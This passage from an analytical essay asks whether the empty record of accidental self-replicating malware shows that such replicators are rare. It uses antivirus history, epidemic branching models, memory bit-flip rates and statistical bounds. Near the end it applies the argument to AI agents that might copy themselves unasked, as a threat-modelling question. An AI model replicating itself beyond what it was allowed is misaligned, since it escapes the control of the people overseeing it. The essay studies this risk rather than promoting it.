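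By 2007 the WildList had become a poor guide to anything unusual. Marx and Dessmann found that only 11 of its 84 listed reporters had submitted anything for the May edition. The list had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, while AV-Test, the testing company where both men worked, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. The list also omitted malware for systems not made by Microsoft and worms that existed only in a computer's memory, such as Code Red and SQL Slammer.

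### The presumption of an author

Marx and Dessmann describe the WildList as covering only "intentionally malicious" software that can replicate. A replicator without an author would not have belonged on the list, even if a reporter had submitted it and described it correctly. In practice, nobody would have checked whether it had an author, because an analyst who receives a new virus would reasonably assume that somebody wrote it. Malware catalogues list unidentified authors as "unknown", and a virus that never had an author would be listed the same way.

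Researchers could recognise an accident when conditions were favourable. They could see that Word had corrupted a macro virus because they had the original for comparison, the damage looked like garbage, and the same fault had caused many earlier cases. They did not have to rule out a deliberate change, since few programmers would fill half a virus with random characters.

It is harder to tell whether a small, tidy change was random or deliberate. Chess pointed out that an antivirus program cannot distinguish random corruption from a deliberate new payload, so the program asked the user to send in a copy. A human analyst has the same difficulty when only a few instructions differ, as they did between some of the IBM PC viruses that Spafford attributed to programmers. He was probably right about nearly all of them. But the changes that matter most to evolution are those that help a virus spread,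 and these also look most like a programmer's work, so an analyst is more likely to recognise an accidental change if it is useless.

Bontchev mentions a popular product that reported every variant of the CIH virus as CIH.1075, a variant that did not exist. Reporters who relied on that scanner could not have said which CIH variant they had, let alone how it arose. Marx and Dessmann write that some antivirus companies detected files without analysing them, once enough competitors detected them.

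A spontaneous replicator might never have been classified as malware. For example, a fault in an office program's update routine could make the program copy itself to every shared folder it can reach, and each copy could do the same when somebody opens it. Because the copies would carry the manufacturer's name and work as usual, an administrator who found them would report a bug. The manufacturer would fix it, and the case would be recorded in a list of software faults that malware researchers are unlikely to search.

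Security companies also keep lists of known harmless files so they don't have to examine them again. Van Liebergen and colleagues had to exclude these files before they could search the telemetry. If the faulty program was on the list, its exact copies would be excluded too, no matter how many machines they had reached.

### Malware that went unnoticed for years

Designed malware can go unnoticed for years even after security companies receive it. When the espionage program Flame came to light in 2012, Mikko Hypponen, who led research at the antivirus company F-Secure, searched the company's archive with his colleagues. In a passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware* (2012), he wrote that they were surprised to find samples from 2010 and 2011, which had arrived through automated reporting and had never been flagged for a closer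 look. Other companies had apparently received samples even earlier, so the whole industry had missed Flame for at least two years.

Hypponen also tried to explain why antivirus companies had failed to catch Stuxnet and Duqu, two other pieces of military malware. He wrote in the full column that similar attacks were highly likely to be under way undetected.

Flame is weak evidence about how visible an accidental replicator would be. Its developers had the skill and motive to hide it, whereas an accidental replicator would have no disguise, and faulty copying might well slow machines or fill disks. In that respect, *d* should be higher for an accidental replicator than for a spy tool.

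On the other hand, the Flame samples could have sat unnoticed in F-Secure's archive even without a disguise, because the company received too many files for people to look at each one. An undisguised replicator that did nothing alarming could go unnoticed for the same reason. The researchers also found the old samples only because they knew by then what Flame looked like. No one has a specimen of an unplanned replicator to compare against the archives, so any that are there will probably remain unidentified.

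Flame says little about the second part of *d*. Once analysts examined it, they had no difficulty in seeing that people had written it.

### Why a large outbreak is hard to miss

The best reason to trust the record is that a replicator makes copies. A single odd file may go unnoticed forever, but a program that reaches a hundred thousand computers could be noticed by any of their users. The record's bias towards troublesome viruses also helps, because a new virus that no product can remove produces more reports than one that scanners handle well, and an accidental replicator would at first be new and hard to remove.

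Some methods of detection do not depend on users or antivirus software. A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to be attacked, so any program that arrives there unasked is suspicious. AV-Test obtained some of its samples from networks of honeypots. Researchers can also monitor blocks of internet addresses that no computer uses. Legitimate traffic has little reason to go there, but a worm that picks its targets at random will eventually try them.

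If a monitor covers one in every 256 addresses, a worm that tries 1,000 random addresses has a 98% chance of hitting it at least once, since the chance of missing every time is (255/256)^1,000. An infected machine can make 1,000 attempts very quickly. Code Red and SQL Slammer were therefore known even though the WildList omitted them.

This kind of monitoring detects only programs that contact strangers' computers. It misses replicators that spread through shared folders, documents or portable drives, because they never contact an unused address. Accidental replicators seem more likely to spread in these ways, since breaking into a distant computer usually requires code that exploits a particular weakness.

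### Ten missed events

Suppose *k* unplanned replicators arose and spread, and each independently had the same chance *d* of being recognised. The probability that none was recognised is (1 − *d*)^*k*. For ten replicators, this is 0.95^10, or about 60%, if *d* = 0.05, and 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if *d* = 0.9. A record with no unplanned replicators would therefore be unremarkable if *d* were 0.05 but practically impossible if it were 0.9.

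The chance of an empty record depends heavily on whether detections are independent. The same companies, products and habits of thought apply to every event, so if analysts overlook one unplanned replicator for a systematic reason, they will probably overlook the next for the same reason. Suppose *d* is equally likely to be 0.05 for all ten events or 0.9 for all ten. The chance of an empty record is then about 30%, half of the 60% above. Putting the average *d*, 0.475, into the formula, which assumes independence, would give only 0.16%.

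Nobody has measured *d* for unplanned replicators, and a single value would be misleading because *d* depends on what arose and how far it spread. Antivirus data were probably best at revealing cumulative evolution in a widespread virus. A long series of changes would leave copies on many machines over a long period, so somebody would almost certainly have samples. Analysts would be less certain to recognize the evolution, because a family that keeps improving looks like the work of an active programmer. But random copying errors also leave harmless clutter, as they did in Sperl's populations, and an analyst who compared the files side by side would have a good chance of noticing it. Somebody would have to have kept the samples, because telemetry that contains only hashes does not allow that comparison. For this kind of event, *d* may be closer to 0.9 than to 0.05.

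The record contains some accidental variants because they were easy to find and sometimes easy to recognise. It will be missing many that scanners counted as copies of their parents, and probably some whose changes looked deliberate, so the number on record is a minimum.

The chance that antivirus data would have revealed a spontaneous replicator depends mostly on how far it spread. If one had arisen from ordinary software and crossed the internet, many analysts would have looked hard for an author and found a familiar program in the code instead. The lack of any such case is good evidence that none occurred. If the replicator stayed on one organisation's computers, somebody there may well have noticed the copies, deleted them and reported a fault, but nobody would have had a reason to describe the code as a new virus without an author. For replicators of this kind, *d* could easily be below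 0.05.

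## Whether chance and defenders would have stopped it before it spread

A new replicator usually starts as one copy, which is easily lost. Its establishment probability, *s*, depends mainly on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of further copies that one copy produces. Most of what antivirus companies and system administrators do against viruses lowers *R*.

### Why growing lines die out

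*R* is an average, so when *R* is 2, one copy may make five further copies and another none. If copying results from many small, independent chances, the number of further copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that it makes none is e^(−*R*). For *R* = 2 this is 13.5%, so about one line in seven ends with its first copy.

Lines can also fail later. A line dies out for good if the first copy makes no copies, or if every copy it makes founds a line that dies out. Each of those lines has the same chance of surviving as the original, *s*. The first copy therefore produces, on average, *Rs* copies whose lines survive, and the chance that it produces none of these is e^(−*Rs*). That is also the chance that the whole line dies out, 1 − *s*, so

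1 − *s* = e^(−*Rs*).

This is a branching process. Charlesworth (2022), *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, describes how the geneticist R. A. Fisher used one to study whether a new mutation would survive in a large population. J. B. S. Haldane then worked out the chance of ultimate survival, which the French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had already found in 1845 while studying how family names die out.

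The equation always has the solution *s* = 0. When *R* is 1 or less, that is the only solution, so the line is certain to die out. When *R* is above 1, there is a second solution, the establishment probability, which has to be found by trial. For *R* = 2, a guess of 0.8 gives 1 − e^(−1.6) = 0.798, and repeating the calculation with that value gives 0.797, where it settles. The establishment probability is therefore about 80% at *R* = 2, but only 18% at *R* = 1.1 and 2% at *R* = 1.01. When *R* is just above 1, *s* is roughly 2(*R* − 1), which is Haldane's approximation.

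At *R* = 1.1, a third of new lines end with the first copy, three-quarters die out within ten generations, and 82% die out eventually. Once a line reaches 50 copies, its probability of dying out by chance is below one in ten thousand if *R* stays the same. Chance therefore ends lines almost only when they are young, before anybody is likely to have noticed them.

### Uneven copying

Under the Poisson distribution, every copy has the same prospects, but a virus on a busy file server has many more chances to spread than one on a home computer. *R* is an average, so it can be the same whether copying is spread evenly or concentrated in a few copies, but the establishment probability differs. For this reason, *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* separates a pathogen's ability to avoid dying out by chance from its ability to reproduce effectively.

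Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with a number called *k*, which is smaller when fewer cases cause more of the spread. The equation then becomes 1 − *s* = (1 + *Rs*/*k*)^(−*k*), as in *Trade-off between local transmission and long-range dispersal drives infectious disease outbreak size*. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimates *k* at about 0.1, which suggests that around 10% of infectious people caused 80% of further infections.

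The table shows *s* for three cases. The middle column, where *k* is 1, describes a virus that infects other machines at a steady rate until somebody cleans its host machine, with cleaning equally likely on any day.

| *R* | Even copying (Poisson) | Steady copying until cleaned (*k* = 1) | As uneven as COVID-19 (*k* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% |
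| 2 | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 16% |

If copying is as uneven as COVID transmission and *R* is 2, 74% of copies make no further copies, so most lines end immediately. The Poisson figures therefore probably overstate a replicator's chance of surviving.

The COVID-19 value is only an illustration, since software spreads differently from a respiratory virus. Steve White, who studied computer viruses at IBM, later warned that reasoning by analogy from biology to computing is "fraught with dangers". But the mathematics applies to anything that makes copies, and the IBM data described below also suggest that a few outbreaks caused most of the damage.

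Uneven spread can also cause large outbreaks even when *R* is below 1, according to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*. A faulty program that rarely copies itself might still reach hundreds of machines if it lands on a shared server. The line would then die out, but it could leave a large enough mess for somebody to investigate.

### The epidemic threshold in IBM's data

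In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White built epidemiological models of computer viruses at IBM and compared them with real infections. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) summarise the approach in *Computer Viruses*. A machine is either infected or not. Each day, an infected machine has some chance of infecting another, usually through an exchanged diskette (the birth rate), and some chance of having its virus discovered and removed (the death rate). A cleaned machine can catch the virus again.

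In this model, *R* is the birth rate divided by the death rate, and the epidemic threshold is *R* = 1. A virus below the threshold may infect a few machines but will certainly die out. A virus above it may also die out early, but if it survives, the number of infected machines rises until new infections and removals balance.

For *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White recorded every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs over several years. The organisations managed incidents centrally, but Kephart and White considered them otherwise typical of large companies. An incident begins when a virus enters an organisation from outside, and its size is the number of PCs infected before somebody cleans it up. The average size was 3.4 PCs while the organisations were first introducing antivirus software, user education and central reporting, and had fallen to 1.6 by 1991.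 In 80% of the 1991 incidents, the virus infected no more than one PC.

Those averages allow a rough estimate of *R* inside the organisations. If an outbreak starts with one PC and *R* is below 1, the expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² and so on, or 1/(1 − *R*). An average of 3.4 then gives an *R* of about 0.7, and 1.6 gives about 0.4. The true values were probably somewhat different, because IBM also counted incidents in which someone found an infected diskette before any PC was infected. Both estimates fit the researchers' conclusion that these organisations were below the epidemic threshold and kept seeing viruses only because new ones arrived from outside.

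Spread was uneven in the earlier period. The 12% of incidents that involved more than five PCs accounted for 59% of all infected PCs.

The simple model fitted the world as a whole less well. In its plainest form, it predicts that a virus levels off when a share 1 − 1/*R* of machines is infected, which is half of them at *R* = 2. To level off at 1%, a virus would need an *R* of almost exactly 1.01. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues found in *Fighting Computer Viruses* that many viruses persisted for long periods in a small fraction of the population, and they thought it implausible that so many would have an *R* just above 1.

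They suggested that the error was to assume that everyone exchanges software with everyone else. People mostly share within small groups, so a virus soon runs out of nearby machines to infect. Simulations with local sharing slowed the early growth and lowered the plateau, but not by enough to match the data. We therefore cannot infer the *R* of successful viruses from their prevalence, and a value of *s* calculated from it would be unreliable.

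The threshold also depends on who is connected to whom. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) derives a threshold for arbitrary networks from an eigenvalue, a single number that summarises the pattern of contacts. eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reports an earlier dispute, in which Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that a computer virus would spread widely even at very low levels of infection. Lloyd, who had reached a somewhat different conclusion with May, replied that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model let a machine catch the virus again and go on spreading it. Where an accidental replicator starts could matter as much as how well it copies itself.

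### Most designed malware never spreads

By early 1992, IBM had collected more than 700 viruses, but Kephart and White had seen only 15% to 20% of them in real incidents, and most of those only once or twice. The share fell as the collection grew. White and colleagues put it below 10% in 1995, and Kephart and colleagues later put it at about 5% of more than 10,000 viruses. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused over two-thirds of incidents, and a hundred others caused the rest.

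Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below the epidemic threshold. Others were badly made. Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou's *On the Evolution of Malware Species* (2012) says that the overwhelming majority of malware is either code written to demonstrate an idea or a flawed attempt.

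The 5% is not an estimate of *s*. It may be too low, because some of these viruses probably never had a chance to spread because nobody released them, and IBM's sample, which was biased towards the United States, would have missed some that spread elsewhere. It may also be too high, because a virus seen once in an incident had not necessarily established itself. Still, the figures show that an author's intention was usually not enough to make a program spread.

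A malware author can improve the odds by releasing many copies. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of starting a lasting lineage, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is 87%. A replicator that arises once by accident has only one attempt, unless a fault in widely installed software turns every installation into a replicator at the same time. Chance would then offer almost no protection.

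Accidental variants start from a program that can already spread, but the parent may have reached its plateau, where each infected machine infects on average only one other before somebody cleans it. A variant that spreads exactly as well as that parent has an *R* of 1 and will eventually disappear. Charlesworth reports Fisher's result that such a variant has only a 2% chance of lasting 100 generations, and that the lines that do last have about 50 copies on average. This helps explain how Word could corrupt macro viruses thousands of times without most of the variants becoming common.

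### What defenders do to R

In the IBM model, *R* is the number of machines a copy infects per day multiplied by the number of days it survives. A virus that infects one new machine every ten days and lasts 30 days on each has an *R* of 3. If a scanner finds each copy after eight days instead, *R* falls to 0.8 and the virus is certain to die out, even though the scanner only shortens infections and doesn't block them.

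A one-off clean-up removes copies of a virus but leaves its *R* unchanged once people stop checking, so an established virus can recover. Before 6 March 1992, the date on which the Michelangelo virus would overwrite data, alarming news reports led huge numbers of people to buy antivirus software and check their machines. White and colleagues report that these checks found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. Incidents then fell for a few months, partly because people had already found infections that they would otherwise have found later, and afterwards rose again. The same clean-up could easily eliminate a new replicator that exists on five machines.

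Kephart and White's 1993 paper describes a policy, which the researchers called a "kill signal", of checking an infected machine's neighbours when somebody in the organisation finds the infection. One discovery can then remove most of a young line, because the copies are still close together. The branching equation assumes that copies succeed or fail independently, so under this policy *s* is lower than the equation gives.

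#### Detecting relatives of known viruses

Antivirus scanners also catch programs that nobody has analysed. Kephart and colleagues report that a scanner's signature for a virus was typically only 16 to 30 of the program's several thousand bytes. IBM developed signatures for whole families of viruses, and one 20-byte signature could recognise dozens of them, including unknown variants.

A scanner that detects a virus will therefore usually detect its accidental variants too. A random change to one byte of a 2,000-byte virus has a 1% chance of landing in a 20-byte signature. Otherwise the scanner treats the variant like the parent, and if it has pushed the parent's *R* below 1, the variant's *R* will be below 1 too. Ferrie expected generic detection to eliminate Flibi for the same reason. The changed copy of CIH that escaped most scanners was a rare exception. Scanners that identified each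 variant exactly, as some did with macro viruses, gave less protection.

Antivirus software would have no signature matching a spontaneous replicator. Some products monitor for virus-like behaviour, such as changes to important files, but Kephart and colleagues note that these raise false alarms because legitimate programs do similar things. The replicator would keep its advantage until somebody noticed it, and it would need to spread fairly well before then.

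#### Patches and takedowns

A patch removes the flaw that a worm uses to enter a machine. If a worm's *R* is 3 when every machine is vulnerable, *R* falls below 1 once more than two-thirds of them are patched. Patching works well against a designed worm that depends on one known weakness. An accidental replicator that spreads through shared folders may use no weakness, so there is nothing to patch until somebody works out what is happening. If the cause turns out to be a fault in a commercial program, the manufacturer can then send a fix to every customer.

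Takedowns, in which companies or the police seize the servers that control infected machines, are useful against malware that needs instructions from its operators. An unplanned replicator would have no operators, but a service provider could still disconnect the machines it runs on.

How much any of this helps depends on how fast the malware spreads. DOS viruses took months or years to become common because people had to carry them on diskettes. White and colleagues contrast them with the first internet worms, which spread within hours. The worm outbreaks usually did not recur once administrators had removed the worm and strengthened their defences. Defenders had enough time against diskette viruses because these spread slowly, and against the worms because they were so conspicuous that people acted at once.

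#### How much credit antivirus software deserves

Inside organisations, Kephart and White credited the new policies with halving the size of incidents. They compared two periods, not similar organisations with and without the policies, so other changes could have contributed. They also tried to estimate the size of incidents at less protected companies from a 1991 survey by the research firm Dataquest. Their estimate was about four infected PCs and diskettes per incident, close to the 3.4 PCs in their own organisations at the start, but it holds only if respondents misread one of the questions.

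White and colleagues at IBM found that antivirus software did not explain which viruses rose or fell worldwide. Even old scanners detected all the common viruses, yet after 1992 those that infected program files declined sharply while those that infected a disk's boot sector, the part a computer reads when it starts, kept increasing. IBM sold antivirus software, so its researchers had good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

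Their explanation was Windows 3.1, which often could not start on a machine with a typical file virus. Users then repaired or reinstalled the system, sometimes without knowing that they had a virus. Boot viruses mostly left Windows working, so users were in no hurry to remove them. Changes in hardware also made other viruses decline. Brain infected only diskettes, so it declined when people began to start their PCs from hard disks, and Stoned declined along with the older size of diskette that carried it.

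An unplanned replicator is more likely than a designed one to crash something and prompt a reinstallation, because no one has tested it on different machines. Ordinary software and impatient users would then have stopped it, and antivirus companies might never have seen a sample. Many of the defenders in the record did not know they were stopping malware.

### Human authors may have got there first

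Another explanation for the missing replicators depends less on chance and detection. Malware authors look for openings deliberately and have a financial reason to be quick. Their malware might have exploited an opening, and prompted somebody to close it, before a random fault happened to use it.

Vlachos and colleagues sorted the WildList's entries from July 1993 to mid-2010 into families and found that the ten largest families' share rose from 38% to 77%. They concluded that somebody who wants to spread malware does better by modifying a well-maintained family than by writing a new one. This offers some support for the view that accidental malware would have failed to spread, because if a competent programmer now struggles to spread malware written from scratch, malware that arose by accident should be even less likely to spread.

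However, their figures are based on entries on a list rather than infected machines, so a family with many versions gets a large share even if each version infected few machines. The list had also become a poor guide by 2007. Even a perfect count would show only that a few families dominated, which could result from better programming as easily as from newcomers being shut out.

It is also doubtful that designed malware would crowd out accidental replicators directly, since two viruses can usually run on the same computer, as Pinfi and the worms it infected did. Designed malware would hinder them mainly by prompting defenders to close the openings it had used. That would obstruct an accidental replicator that needed to break into machines. It would do much less to stop one that spread through an office program's normal functions, which malware authors might never have thought worth exploiting.

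The early years of the IBM PC offer a partial test. IBM began selling the PC in 1981, and the Brain virus appeared about five years later. In between, there were almost no designed viruses on these machines and no antivirus industry, and no spontaneous replicator is on record from them. But there were far fewer PCs than in the 1990s, people exchanged software less, and nobody was collecting samples. A replicator would have had less to stop it, but finding it would also have depended on luck. The period is too small a sample to rule out competition as the explanation.

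### What an empty record measures

The record reflects the behaviour of both software and defenders, so it does not measure how often replicators arise. How far it undercounts them depends on *s*, the average probability that a replicator becomes established. Suppose nine of every ten spontaneous replicators have an *R* below 1 and the tenth has an *R* of 1.1. Then *s* is about 1.8% if copying is even and about 0.2% if it is as uneven as COVID-19 transmission. These inputs are invented, since nobody has measured *R* for a population of accidental replicators, but an *s* of 1% or less seems entirely possible for spontaneous origin. The same record would then be consistent with at least 80 times as many origin events as it would be if *s* were 80%.

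For an accidental variant, *s* would depend on what the change did. It would be close to zero for a harmless change in a virus that had levelled off, and perhaps 2% to 18% for a change that gave a 10% advantage. A variant that escaped detection altogether might do much better until the scanner was next updated.

Those who find the record reassuring can reply that AI agents will have defenders too. If chance, fragile software and antivirus companies stopped every unplanned replicator for forty years, it may not matter how many there were, because people fear outbreaks and there has not been one. This is a reasonable reply for forecasting outbreaks, since the forecast depends on the product of *w* and *s*, and the record is evidence about that product.

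The reply assumes that the combined effect of chance and defenders would carry over to agents, but part of that effect came from particular conditions. Scanners did well against variants because the variants resembled known viruses. Human response was fast enough for diskettes because people carried them by hand, and Kephart and colleagues already expected that to change once software began exchanging files without people. Defences against agents may be better or worse than these, and we can't tell which from the malware record. Using the argument to justify spending less on defence would also be circular, because defence is part of the reason the record is empty.

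The reply also does not apply to the claim that agents are unlikely to start replicating without anyone planning it. That claim is about how often such replication starts, and an agent that copies itself unasked has started replicating even if an administrator deletes every copy within the hour.

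## How many chances there were, and what the empty record rules out

The absence of wild-evolved malware is more informative if there were many chances for it to evolve. For a virus, only a faulty copy is such a chance, because an exact copy introduces nothing new. For an ordinary program, the equivalent is a fault that changes what the program does. Arguments from malware usually count computers or copies instead, and either number runs into the billions, but faulty copies were far rarer.

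### Billions of copies, few errors

The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how far apart the two counts can be. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated its activity from the traffic that reached monitored blocks of internet addresses. Every probe contained a whole 376-byte copy of the worm, and within about three minutes the infected machines were sending more than 55 million copies a second. At that rate, they would have sent about 200 billion copies in an hour, by which time many sites had begun to block the traffic.

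Only about 75,000 of the 200 billion copies started a new infection. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, which they regard as a minimum. If there were 75,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, one copy in 57,000 reached one of them, or about 3.5 million copies in all. Slammer had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so most of those 3.5 million reached a machine that was already infected.

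The Code Red worm of 2001 infected more machines than Slammer, over 359,000, with far fewer attempts. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the two outbreaks, a machine with Code Red made about six probes a second. A machine with Slammer averaged about 4,000 a second during that worm's early growth. The number of copies sent therefore mostly measures how fast a worm works, and is a poor guide to how many chances it had to change.

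To count those chances we need an error rate. Heat, faulty hardware and radiation occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. *BitSquatting* (2026), a talk at a meeting of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, recounts a 2003 Belgian election in which a candidate received 4,096 extra votes. Investigators blamed a flipped bit, and 4,096 is 2^12, an amount a single flipped bit can add.

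The talk puts the error rate of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, at around 1,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit, or one error every five days in a gigabyte. This is only a rough guide to a computer's main memory, for which published rates differ by factors of a thousand or more. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder and Pinheiro, 2009) analysed 2.5 years of main memory errors in a large fleet of Google's servers and describes them as a common form of hardware failure. In large fleets, a small share of the machines produces most of the errors, so the average overstates what happens on a typical machine.

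At ICANN's rate, one bit would flip about every six months in the 28 million or so bytes that Slammer's 75,000 running copies occupied together. The chance of a flip during the first hour was about one in 5,000. Leaving aside damage to copies crossing the network, Slammer probably sent 200 billion copies without a single error in the code they came from.

Conficker, a Windows worm, had much more time. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) reports that its first two versions together infected several million machines. Researchers later took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, and the worm's operators abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after that.

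Suppose Conficker's code took up one megabit of memory on each of a million machines. At ICANN's rate, one bit would flip somewhere in that population every hour, or about 53,000 in six years. With a neutral fraction of 0.5%, about 260 of those flips would leave a working variant, and with Sperl's 11.5%, about 6,000 would. The true numbers are probably lower, because a flip in memory disappears when the machine restarts unless the worm has already passed on the altered code. Any surviving variants would have kept contacting the same addresses, where researchers would have counted them as ordinary Conficker.

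### Stray requests as a measure of flipped bits

Domain names offer a way to observe flipped bits on ordinary people's devices. If one bit flips in a stored name, the computer contacts a different address, and whoever has registered that address can count the visitors. *Bitsquatting* (Nikiforakis, Van Acker and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by the security researcher Artem Dinaburg, who registered about 30 names one bit away from popular ones, such as Microsoft's with a 2 in place of the r. Over seven or eight months, these names received 52,317 requests from 12,949 internet addresses. Some were automatic requests for Windows updates, which typing mistakes cannot explain.

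ICANN's speaker repeated the exercise with 17 names and logged 54,146 requests in a month and 18 days. That total leaves out automated scrapers and one name that an old fraud campaign had used.

Neither total is a count of errors. If a bit flips in a web page that a server holds in memory, every visitor to the page may follow the wrong link until the server reloads it, so one flip can produce thousands of requests. Some requests may not come from flipped bits. ICANN's talk shows a web address with several wrong letters and concludes that when one bit flips, many often do. But the address has n in place of h and i in place of l, mistakes a program might also make when reading text in a picture. Nikiforakis and colleagues studied whether speculators believed Dinaburg's findings, not whether the findings were correct. Over nine months they found 5,366 registered names that were one bit away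 from popular ones, most of which already existed when the study began.

Dinaburg also estimated, conservatively in his view, that devices without error-correcting memory have 614,400 memory errors an hour worldwide, or about 5.4 billion a year. Most of these would have hit data or unused memory, but the figure is probably the best available for how often hardware has damaged ordinary software at random. It serves below as a generous upper count of the chances for a spontaneous replicator.

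### What checksums and exact copying remove

Computers catch most errors in transit with checksums, which are numbers calculated from the data and sent along with them. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the data if the results don't match. Cisco (2013) reports in slides that Duane Wessels of the domain company VeriSign followed up Dinaburg's work and found that the errors did not arise while name lookups crossed the network, where the checksums worked.

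If a bit flips in a worm's code in memory before the machine sends it, the machine calculates a correct checksum for the damaged code and the receiver accepts it. Checksums therefore remove most network errors from the count, but not these memory errors.

Checksums occasionally fail on the network too. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a faulty switch at Twitter that damaged the data passing through it. Switches recalculate the Ethernet checksum, so it can be correct for data the switch itself has damaged. The TCP checksum adds the data up in 16-bit pieces, so it misses two flipped bits if they are in the same position in different pieces and flip in opposite directions. This happens about once in 32 cases when two bits flip at random.

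Jones later estimated in *checksum failure is a kernel bug* that around 0.5% of packets left the switch with two wrong bits, so about one packet in 6,400 could have passed TCP's check. A fault in the operating system also contributed. Some damaged data reached a temporary store and kept causing errors after the team replaced the switch, until somebody cleared the store. On most days, though, no machine in Twitter's fleet received a packet with a bad TCP checksum. Jones concluded that the usual assumption of evenly spread errors is wrong.

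These protections made copying nearly exact. At ICANN's rate, a one-megabit program that spends a minute in memory while copying itself has about a one in 60 million chance of picking up an error there. The macro viruses of the 1990s changed so often because faults in Word damaged them, and no checksum covered that damage. Such software faults probably made far more bad copies than flipped bits did, but nobody has counted them. The hardware figures are too low for programs that faulty software corrupted, but may be about right for the rest.

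### Why copies are not independent trials

Even a correct count of faulty copies would exaggerate the evidence, because they are copies of the same few programs. Slammer's 376 bytes contain 3,008 bits, so there are only 3,008 ways to flip one of them. If none of those changes improves the worm, another hundred billion copies won't produce one that does. More copies add evidence only about rarer errors, such as two flips at once, which can happen in about 4.5 million ways.

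Conficker is much larger, and at the size assumed above it had about a million possible single flips, so nearly all of the 53,000 errors would have been different. But they all happened to closely related versions of one program, written in one language and spreading in one way, so they were likely to succeed or fail for the same reasons. If Conficker's code was too brittle to change, that would be true of every copy.

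Survey statisticians count *n* trials from the same group as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two of them. If ρ is only 0.01, Conficker's 53,000 errors count as about 100 independent trials. Fifty-three billion errors would also count as about 100, because the number of independent trials cannot exceed 1/ρ. Nobody knows ρ for copying errors in viruses, but it is unlikely to be zero.

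Each new design, by contrast, adds a fresh set of trials, so the number of distinct designs is often the better count. That number is modest. By 1997 researchers had collected more than 10,000 viruses, but IBM had seen only about 5% of them in real incidents. That leaves around 500 that had much chance to change in the wild, and fewer if close relatives count once. Some of the variety among designs also comes from deliberate revision. Porras and colleagues describe Conficker's first two versions as the start of a chain of revisions meant to keep the epidemic going despite attempts to eradicate it. People made those revisions, so they add designs without adding any accidental change.

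### The rule of three

If an event has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so when no events have occurred in *n* trials, we can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n* (the rule of three). This limit depends heavily on what we count as a trial. If every copy that Slammer sent in its first hour were an independent trial, the limit on *p* would be 1.5 in 100 billion. With 500 designs as the trials, it is 0.6%, which is 400 million times higher.

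We can avoid choosing a unit by counting years. If recorded events occur independently at a constant average rate λ per year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). This equals 5% when λ*T* is 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/*T*. The Brain virus appeared in 1986, so *T* is 40 years in 2026 and the limit is 0.075 recorded events a year, or about one every 13 years.

This is the highest rate that the empty record allows, and the true rate could be zero. If the rate were exactly 0.075 a year, a 40-year record would still be empty one time in 20.

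The limit applies to recorded events. An origin event enters the record only if the new line establishes itself (probability *s*) and somebody then recognises it (probability *d*), so the limit on origin events is 0.075/(*s* × *d*). Nobody has measured either probability for unplanned replicators, and plausible values give very different limits.

If *s* = 0.18, the value for a reproduction number of 1.1 with even copying, and *d* = 0.1, only 1.8% of origin events would reach the record, and the limit is about 4.2 a year. At that limit, 167 unplanned replicators could have arisen over the whole period, with about a 5% chance that none reached the record. If *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.95, 76% of origin events would reach the record, and the limit falls to about 0.1 a year.

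### Comparing two hypotheses

We can compare how well two hypotheses predict the record to see how much it should change anybody's mind, which a limit doesn't measure. Suppose one person believes that unplanned replicators arise on average once in ten years, and another believes they arise once in a thousand years.

If every event reached the record, the first hypothesis would predict four recorded events since 1986, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−4), or 1.8%. The second would predict 0.04 events, and the chance of none would be 96%. An empty record would therefore be 52 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then be 98% sure of the second.

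With *s* = 0.18 and *d* = 0.1, the chance of silence is 93% under the first hypothesis and 99.9% under the second. The ratio is only 1.07 to 1, so the same person should move from 50% to 52% on the second hypothesis. In general the ratio is e^(3.96 × *s* × *d*), where 3.96 is how many more origin events the first hypothesis predicts in 40 years than the second.

| Case | *s* | *d* | Upper limit on origin events | Silence favours "once in 1,000 years" by |
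|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event recorded | 1 | 1 | one in 13 years | 52 to 1 |
| Spreads well, easy to recognise | 0.8 | 0.95 | one in 10 years | 20 to 1 |
| Barely spreads, hard to recognise | 0.18 | 0.1 | 4 a year | 1.07 to 1 |
| Rarely spreads, stays local | 0.01 | 0.05 | 150 a year | 1.002 to 1 |

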